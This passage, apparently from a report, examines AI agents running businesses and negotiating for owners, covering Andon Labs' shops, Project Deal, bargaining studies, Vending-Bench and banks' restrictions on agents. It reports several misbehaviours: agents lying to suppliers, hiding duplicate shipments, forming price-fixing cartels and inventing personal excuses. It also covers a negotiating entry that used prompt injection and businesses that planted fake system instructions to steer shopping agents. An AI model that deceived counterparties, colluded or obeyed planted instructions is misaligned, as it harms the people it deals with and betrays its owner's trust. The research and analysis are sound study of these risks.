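Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared after about two weeks of trading. Two weeks is too short to judge a café, because new places attract curious visitors and this one had an unusual story. A boom in sales also doesn't show that the café made a profit.

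According to Fortune, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help. Petersson describes the company's ventures as having no human "decision-makers", although people do the physical work.

Mona's ordering shows why those people matter. In the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these details from Andon Labs' post, which also says that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

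These mistakes cost little, and human managers also order badly. But a person who had stood in the kitchen would have known there was no stove, whereas Mona had only the information that people volunteered or that it requested.

### Owners' reports and revenue claims

Andon Labs pays to study its agents, so it can report a loss without embarrassment. People who use agents to build their own businesses usually want customers or readers, and they often write about the business before they have many results to report.

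Luna's own early writing is similarly optimistic. *On Running a Real Business*, posted on the shop's thirteenth day, reported growing revenue, agreements with local artists and a new book club. This may all have been true, but revenue nearly always grows in the two weeks after a shop opens, and about five months later the figures showed that the model had cost more than the shop's total takings.

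*The Employees Problem* is Kropp's more candid account of using a team of agents to develop a subscription service. Kropp had assumed that an engineer would need to work through the first versions with an agent before the agents could build alone, but he reports that he was wrong. An agent called PRISM, acting as product manager, first wrote a full description of what the product should do, which fits Anthropic's experience that its shopkeeper improved when it had to follow a procedure. Kropp's account is evidence that agents can build a product, but it provides little evidence about whether they can run a company that sells it. Programmers can test software before anyone buys it, whereas Luna could learn that people didn't want a $48 book only by failing to sell it.

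Kropp planned to charge $49 a month, just above the estimated cost of the models and infrastructure. This was a target price for an unproven product, so it doesn't count as revenue. The margin would be thin. If the service cost $45 a month to run for each customer, $4 would remain for everything else. A typical American card processor charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $1.72 on a $49 payment, which leaves $2.28. A thousand customers would then bring in $2,280 a month before advertising, refunds or pay for the owner. The business would lose money every month on a heavy user who cost $50 to serve.

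A report of "$49,000 a month in revenue" would be accurate for the same business. A payment company's sales records would confirm that customers had paid, but readers would need the owner's AI model bills to tell whether the agents had made a profit. Both sales and model costs are available for Luna's shop. Owners' posts about agent businesses would be far more useful if they included model costs.

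### Handing over the paperwork but keeping the signature

Some commercial products give an agent one part of a business to handle. O'Bannon's *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit* (2026) reports that Aion, a finance platform for growing companies, launched an agent on 2 November 2026 that pays bills, follows up on invoices and prepares monthly reports. The agent prepares each payment, signature or message, then waits for a person to approve it. AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026) explains that someone with approval rights has to sign in to Aion and approve the action there, and that a "yes" typed into the chat doesn't count. This guide promotes the approach, and neither article tests whether the control works.

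The design would still have stopped the trick at the *Journal*, because a forged board document might convince the agent that a payment was proper but wouldn't give the forger an approved person's login. The design wouldn't stop a tired owner from approving a false invoice. Users approve 93% of their coding agent's prompts, which suggests that some owners will do so.

The set-ups divide control in quite different ways:

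| | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market | Aion's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | A person checked each purchase | Luna, with a company card and access to banking | A person approves each payment |
| Signing | The agent had no authority to hire | Andon Labs signed the lease | A person approves each signature |
| Employing people | Andon Labs' staff did the physical work | Andon Labs | The client company |
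| Stopping the agent | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | The client, by refusing approval |

Luna had the most freedom over money, and Andon Labs protected itself mainly by giving it access to only $100,000. Luna could waste all of that, and the limit didn't stop it from promising to spend more. If it agreed by email to buy $200,000 worth of candles, the supplier might expect Andon Labs to pay in full.

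Closing a business also takes more than stopping the agent that runs it. Andon Labs could switch Luna off immediately and save about $6,500 a month in model costs, but it would still have employees to pay or lay off, hundreds of unsold books and candles, and a lease with more than two years to run.

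## Experiments on agents that bargain and trade

In an experiment, researchers can run the same sale many times, change only the model or its instructions, and compare the prices. Stories about successful purchases don't show how much the agent mattered, because a car buyer can't go back and buy the same car with a different agent. Researchers can also see both sides' price limits, which a real buyer can't.

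### How a weaker agent costs its owner money

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $60 for a used bicycle, and the seller will accept $40 or more. At any price in between, both are better off and their gains add up to $20. Economists call this $20 the surplus, and the price determines how the buyer and seller split it.

| The buyer's agent | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains as well as the seller's | $50 | $10 | $10 |
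| Bargains less well | $55 | $5 | $15 |
| Reveals the $60 limit | $60 | $0 | $20 |

The weaker agent pays only 10% more than the stronger one, but its owner gains half as much. It can also truthfully report that it bought the bicycle for $5 under her limit. To find out what she missed, she would have to know the lowest price the seller would accept or watch a better agent buy the same bicycle.

### Project Deal

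Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025, in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting their owners, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

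Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees didn't know about the different models until afterwards. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were actually carried out. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

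For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the differences were around 12% to 13%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

In the market that counted, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, using Haiku rather than Opus for every deal would have cost someone about $14, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make. Anthropic warns that its estimates may overstate Opus's advantage in haggling, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may also have been better at finding good ones. An owner would benefit from that skill too.

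Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

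This last comparison is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. A standard statistical test would have detected a preference only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus. But these people could compare several outcomes for the same belongings, which real owners can't do, and many still preferred the weaker agent's results. Some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

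The agents also made mistakes that had little to do with price. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, blamed its slow reply on a recent house move that it had made up. This did no harm among colleagues, but an insurer or a landlord might rely on a false personal detail.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with coworkers they would see again. Both models are about a year old, so the dollar figures may not hold for newer models. But owners will probably keep using agents of unequal quality, because the best models usually cost more.

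### Simulated shoppers with a budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated more expensive purchases. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and used 50 of the products in the main experiment. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller and could bargain for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

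To measure the cost of a weaker agent, the researchers compared 39 purchases that several pairs of models had all completed. When DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.11%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer's agent, the discount was 2.99%. The buyer therefore lost about half the discount and paid about 2% more. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the 2% figure mostly reflects home purchases and may not apply to a phone.

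Sellers lost more than buyers from having a weak agent. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from one of the weaker models, the seller received 7% to 14% less than when the agents were evenly matched. A private seller who uses a small free model to sell a car to a dealer with a better one could therefore lose more than a buyer in the same position.

Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price. The seller's agent would ask about the budget early on, and the buyer's agent would disclose it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller's agent would then ask for a price close to that figure. DeepSeek's models and the newest OpenAI models in the test didn't overpay in this way, which suggests that better models can avoid the mistake.

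Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents accepting any price below the budget instead of negotiating for a lower one. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since an agent with a budget below the retail price can stay within it only by getting a discount. Even so, an owner who hopes to pay $30,000 for a car has little reason to tell the agent that they have $45,000 in the bank.

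### Whether agents keep to a spending limit

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often buyers' agents agreed to a price above their budget:

| Buyer's model | Over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

Agents went over budget only when their budget was below the retail price. Stronger models usually did better, but o3, the best negotiator overall, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini.

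The limit in this test was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. A payment card with a $500 limit would decline a $550 purchase, though it would still let the agent pay $500 for something worth $400.

All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and few owners would now choose GPT-3.5. The exact failure rates are probably out of date, at least for the strongest models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining over supply contracts, also found an advantage for more capable models, which captured more of the surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave their side worse off than no deal.

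### What the owner's instructions can change

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for every agent and varied the instructions. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. The scenarios included buying a chair, renting a home and agreeing on the terms of a job.

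Agents with warmer instructions, which emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached more deals but gained less per deal. Agents with more dominant instructions gained more from the deals they made. In the bicycle example, a tough agent that pays $48 but closes the deal only half the time would gain its owner an average of $6 per attempt, while a friendly agent that pays $52 and closes nine times out of ten would gain her $7.20.

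The contestants wrote their own instructions and GPT-4.5 rated how warm or cold they were, so warmth was not assigned at random. People who write friendly instructions may also write clearer ones, which could explain some of the effect on how many deals an agent reached.

In Project Deal, by contrast, the bargaining style owners asked for made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for these, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. With only 69 people, Anthropic could easily have missed a modest effect, and Opus 4.5 may respond to such instructions differently from GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting did affect their agents' results.

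The entry that captured the most value in the competition relied partly on prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that got the other agent to reveal what offers it would make. Whenever that agent then made a worse offer, the attacker asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The attack got good prices, but opposing agents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

The agent in the best all-round entry had instructions to prepare before bargaining by working out its priorities, an acceptable price range and what the other side might want. The entry also included safeguards to keep this analysis from the other agent. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for value captured. An owner could copy this approach without knowing much about AI.

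In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents described these preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals. The opening offers had much more influence on the final agreement. When the researchers made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual messages looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. An agent's owner could therefore see sensible reasoning throughout the transcript and still have got a poor deal.

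### Choosing whom to buy from

An agent has to find a seller before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulated this stage with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. In one version, the customers wanted particular Mexican dishes from a restaurant with features such as live music or outdoor seating. Their agents had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

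The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price paid, and set the value at twice the average price of the order. If a dish normally costs $11, a meal at a restaurant that meets the customer's requirements is worth $22, so paying $11 leaves a gain of $11. If the restaurant lacks the live music the customer asked for, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses the $11. This scoring is harsher than real life, where most people would still eat the meal.

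When the agents started with the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results.

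Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it over two others between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses might compete on speed instead of price or quality.

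When an agent takes the first offer, its owner loses money only if a later offer would have been better. In a related test, the researchers used three identical businesses and varied only their order in the search results. If the businesses in the proposal test were also identical, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first offer. In a car negotiation, however, the owner could miss a second dealer who charges $600 less. Telling the agent to collect several quotes first, as Stuyvenberg did, is a sensible precaution.

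Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the agents by putting fake awards, invented customer reviews, or text that looked like a system instruction to choose them in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the business that used the fake instructions. Researchers at Northeastern University found that OpenClaw agents had a related weakness, in that people other than the owner could get them to act.

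The market study dates from October 2025. Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that newer models may be harder to fool, but a seller who finds just one trick that works on a popular agent can use it on thousands of buyers.

### Vending-Bench

A single purchase gives an agent little chance to get confused or develop bad habits. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) therefore has agents run a simulated vending machine business for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed badly. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around when the model's context window filled up, so the loss of earlier messages can't explain all of them.

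In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge it, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

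By late September 2026, the leading models were making thousands of dollars, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Each model's average comes from five or six runs, and results vary a lot between runs, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score in the table.

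The score leaves out the cost of using the model. A simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so either would still have made a healthy profit with that cost deducted. At Andon Labs' real shop in San Francisco, the models cost more than the shop took in. The simulation is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't predict whether a real business will make money.

### Invented quotes and price-fixing

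Andon Labs reads the agents' emails and reasoning as well as their balances. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. An owner who didn't read the emails would see only a saving of 35 cents per soda.

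GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied, so an agent evidently doesn't need to deceive suppliers to do well in this test.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They are free to fix prices, though some models recognise that this would be illegal in a real market. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which all the agents were buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

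Each machine has a short-term incentive to cheat. Suppose three machines share 30 customers a day, and everyone buys from the cheapest. When all three charge $2.15, each sells ten drinks and makes a $6.50 profit. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 drinks and makes $19.20 a day until the others respond.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, and refunded customers a total of $8.54. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it, but still lied to suppliers.

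Newer models haven't always behaved better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But Fable 5's reasoning suggests the price-fixing was deliberate. The model described it as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

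These rates don't show how often a personal agent would cheat a real counterparty. The agent's instructions make its bank balance the sole measure of its performance, and Fable 5 sometimes justified its behaviour by noting that the customers weren't real. Still, many owners give their agents similar goals, such as getting the lowest price, without mentioning honesty. An owner who doesn't want invented quotes sent in their name should forbid them and check the sent folder.

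### Simulated profits and real losses

Andon Labs has since moved the contest from simulation to real businesses. *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports on 15 online businesses that agents invented and ran themselves, with products including funeral programmes and translations. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and the results cover the first 77 hours after launch on 30 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

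| Model, with five businesses each | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Every business lost money. Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Three days is too short to judge a new business, since most spend money before they have customers. The number of sales may be a better early sign than the size of the loss, and Claude was well ahead on sales.

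In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose, and the harmful options included activities on the dark web. The researchers supplied these options, and two of the newer models tested had their refusals removed, so the study shows a possible risk but doesn't measure how often ordinary agents turn to crime.

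### Agents that couldn't ask

These trading experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would ask before taking a consequential step, because most of them didn't allow it to ask. Project Deal's agents couldn't consult their owners. Vending-Bench tells the agent that the company won't provide help, and the real businesses had to run without human assistance. Astra came closest to holding back when it refused to accept websites' terms of service, though it had nobody to ask.

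People may prefer to be asked before an agent acts, even if the results are worse. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 200 people, led by a researcher also named Zhu, that compared an AI adviser with an agent that negotiated for them. Participants got better results from the agent but preferred the adviser, which left them in control. For small purchases, an owner might reasonably accept a slightly worse price for the chance to stop the agent from buying a snowboard they already have.

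## What banks, platforms, incident registers and surveys record

Banks and shops deal directly with personal agents, so what they know doesn't depend on owners posting about them. But these sources have their own interests. A bank that blocks agents has to justify this to its customers, and a security firm that counts incidents usually sells protection against them.

### Agents inside bank accounts

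Most of the agents that US banks found in customer accounts in October 2026 had logged in with usernames and passwords the customers had given them. Mills, who broke the story, reported that bank executives called the situation horrifying, and that banks were rewriting their terms of service and planning how to restore customers' access after a serious incident.

Mills's sources didn't describe how the banks detected the agents. Fraud systems generally check the device, the network address and how quickly someone moves between pages. A login by an agent on a company's cloud computer may appear to come from an unfamiliar machine, while a login by an agent on the owner's computer can look much like the owner's. Even if a bank correctly detects that software has logged in, it can't tell from that whether the customer asked for what the software is doing.

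Several banks announced limits within about a week. As PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) summarised them, outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own. The details come from the banks' statements and from people who spoke anonymously:

| Institution | What it restricts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Risk to clients and the bank |
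| Citi | Agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Protecting accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | Nobody has settled who is liable for a payment an agent authorises |
| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms, according to unnamed sources | None reported |
| Charles Schwab | Agents it hasn't authorised | Control over logins and the customer's experience |

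Customers of JPMorgan and Citi can still share their data through open banking. Typically, the customer signs in on the bank's own page and allows a named company to read certain information, without giving that company the password. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have read-only access. Muse uses a similar connection through the financial technology company Plaid, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). Users can ask Muse about their balances, transactions and investments, but the agent can't empty an account by mistake because its access is read-only.

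Another possible compromise is to let assistants act only with a person's approval. In August, Scalable Capital, a German bank, let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades for its customers, who had to approve each one. The assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Bank of America has also said it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

### Jamie Dimon and David Sacks

On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents because letting any in was "just too risky" for clients and for the bank. "You don't want rogue agents," he said. JPMorgan was building its own tools to protect customers and would keep outside agents out until those tools were ready.

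A "rogue agent" could be a customer's own agent making a mistake or a criminal's agent that the customer never authorised. Hong's article cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Blocking Muse wouldn't stop such criminals, but it would help if one of them took over a customer's assistant. According to Vogel, the security researcher Patrick Wardle exposed a flaw in Muse's Mac app in September that could have let malware already on the computer take over the assistant. Meta quickly patched it.

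David Sacks, a White House adviser, countered that customers had shared their data willingly and that these cases were "in no way cyberattacks". He has a good point about most of the logins. When a customer gives an assistant her password and asks it to check her balance, nobody has broken in, and calling it a break-in exaggerates the problem.

Permission to log in doesn't cover everything the agent then does. Suppose a customer asks her agent to find out why a bill payment failed, and it moves $3,000 from her savings to cover the bill. She willingly shared her password but didn't approve the transfer. The complaint that an agent reportedly made to a bank may have been a smaller case of this.

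Sharing the password may also weaken her position afterwards. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes a person in the banking industry as saying that banks usually block such transactions but can't treat them as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. The banks and Sacks therefore agree more than they seem to. If sharing the password counts as consent, there was no attack, but the customer may have trouble getting the $3,000 back under payment rules.

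The banks would lose money even if agents worked perfectly. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that lenders told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, and an assistant could move the cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. At 4%, a household with $10,000 in checking would earn $400 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Apollo's chief economist estimated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

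The security concerns may still be valid. An agent that misreads a question about cancellation terms can cancel a flight, and one with a bank login could make a similar mistake with a rent payment. But a bank that wanted only to prevent mistakes could let agents prepare transfers for customers to approve. If banks still refuse to allow this once their own tools are ready, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

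The number of agents involved may be small. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily report on how often the firm has blocked an agent, and said, "it's not many". He thought people weren't using agents that way for their finances. The report can include only agents that Schwab detected, so it would omit any that passed for their owners.

Regulators had privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu, though some officials thought the law might need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. By early November, financial-services lawyers were saying that the growing use of agents in financial transactions could test consumer-protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. A month later, regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies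 for agents were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Regulators seem to have little objection to the blocks, but they may still object to the banks' terms on losses.

### Resy's suspension of an Instinct user

Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has much less at stake than a bank, but it also acted against an agent. It temporarily suspended a user's account after the agent, Instinct, made many booking attempts. Repeated automated attempts can burden a booking service and take tables that other diners want, even if the user wants every reservation.

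The service suspended the customer's account because the agent was using it and had no separate account to close. She may not have known how often the agent was trying. If she had asked it to keep looking for a table at a popular restaurant, she may have expected a few checks a day, while the agent might have tried every few minutes.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day.

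On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon's warning. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which involved a service that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, temporarily suspended the order.

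On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on who accesses Amazon's computers. When a shopper asks Comet's assistant to find a kettle, the browser on her computer loads Amazon's page. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

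Amazon argued that an agent does more than an ordinary browser, which only displays pages, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared its assistant to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The judges didn't choose between the comparisons, but they warned that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

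The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). It is also narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented. The judges applied the test for a preliminary injunction and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. The case then went back to the lower court.

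Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint in the lower court, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

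This allegation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet works. According to a brief supporting Perplexity, the company's servers never directly access Amazon's, and the court found this consistent with both sides' descriptions. If Amazon can show that the servers did connect directly, it can argue that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's computers.

### Can a platform refuse an agent its customer has authorised?

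A platform can usually block an agent even if a customer has authorized it, because the customer can't waive the platform's rules for its own website. Amazon blocked Muse from its store in the same month that it lost its appeal to the full court. The August ruling limits Amazon's ability to treat an agent's provider as a hacker, but it doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in.

As Rijo explains, the ruling covers agents that run on a shopper's own machine, and Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. Rijo's warning that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar" therefore overstates the ruling. OpenClaw fits the ruling's description when it shops through a browser on its owner's computer. Instinct works from its own cloud computer, so Amazon could argue that Instinct's provider, rather than the shopper, is entering Amazon's servers. If both agents bought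 the same kettle for the same person, only Instinct's provider could be at risk under the anti-hacking law.

If the customer is the one accessing the website, the platform's obvious remedy is to cancel her order or suspend her account, as Resy did. For many customers, a suspension would be worse than a lawsuit against a company they have no stake in, because an Amazon account may hold years of purchases and a bank account may receive their wages.

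A bank has stronger reasons than a shop to refuse an agent. A customer can usually return a kettle ordered by mistake, but a bank may be unable to recover a transfer once the recipient has withdrawn the money. The bank also has to know who is moving the money. The Ninth Circuit didn't rule on these duties, so a customer can't rely on the Perplexity decision to make JPMorgan give her agent access.

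Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are developing Poppy, a standard way for a personal agent to identify itself to a company and get its customer's permission. It could help a bank tell a customer's agent from a thief's. It would also make agents that identify themselves easy to block, while agents that impersonate their owners might still get through. Providers have little reason to adopt such a standard unless platforms offer something in return, such as permission to make payments below a certain amount.

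### Manifold's 59 incidents

Banks publish few details about individual cases, and incident registers try to collect such details from many places. Manifold, a security firm, launched a public register of AI agent incidents in late October 2026. Vogel reports that the register listed 59 incidents since July 2025, 42 of them disclosed in the previous four months. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls, such as software that flags suspicious activity, detected only 11 of the 59.

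On these figures, disclosures rose from about 1.4 a month in the first year to more than ten a month. Some of the newly disclosed incidents probably happened earlier, because half of all cases took at least 70 days to emerge. For the same reason, the register must still be missing many incidents from September and October. The 70-day figure is probably too low, since it excludes incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

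The low number of alarms supports Vogel's argument that failures are hard to see, but it applies mainly to companies, since households don't have security teams. Stanton herself noticed the email that Instinct had sent. An alarm would not have helped, because the agent was using access she had given it.

Vogel uses the register in an article about personal assistants but doesn't break down the 59 cases by type. A company's customer-service bot leaking records and a personal assistant sending an email its owner didn't want could both count as agent incidents. A security firm is also more likely to record break-ins and leaks than $200 restaurant fees. The total therefore can't be used as a count of personal agents that acted without approval.

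### What one entry means in two public databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both cover the deletion of Summer Yue's email, but they build their entries differently. A human editor prepared the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), which names Yue, describes what she said happened and links to one *Business Insider* article. The entry dates the incident to 23 February, but the database only created it on 18 June, so a count of its OpenClaw incidents in May would have missed one of the best-known cases.

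The database also groups an event under an existing entry as a "variant" if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. If 50 more owners lost mail to OpenClaw because a summary dropped their instructions, the database might still show one incident. This is sensible for a catalogue of ways AI can fail, but it means the number of entries doesn't measure how often each failure happens.

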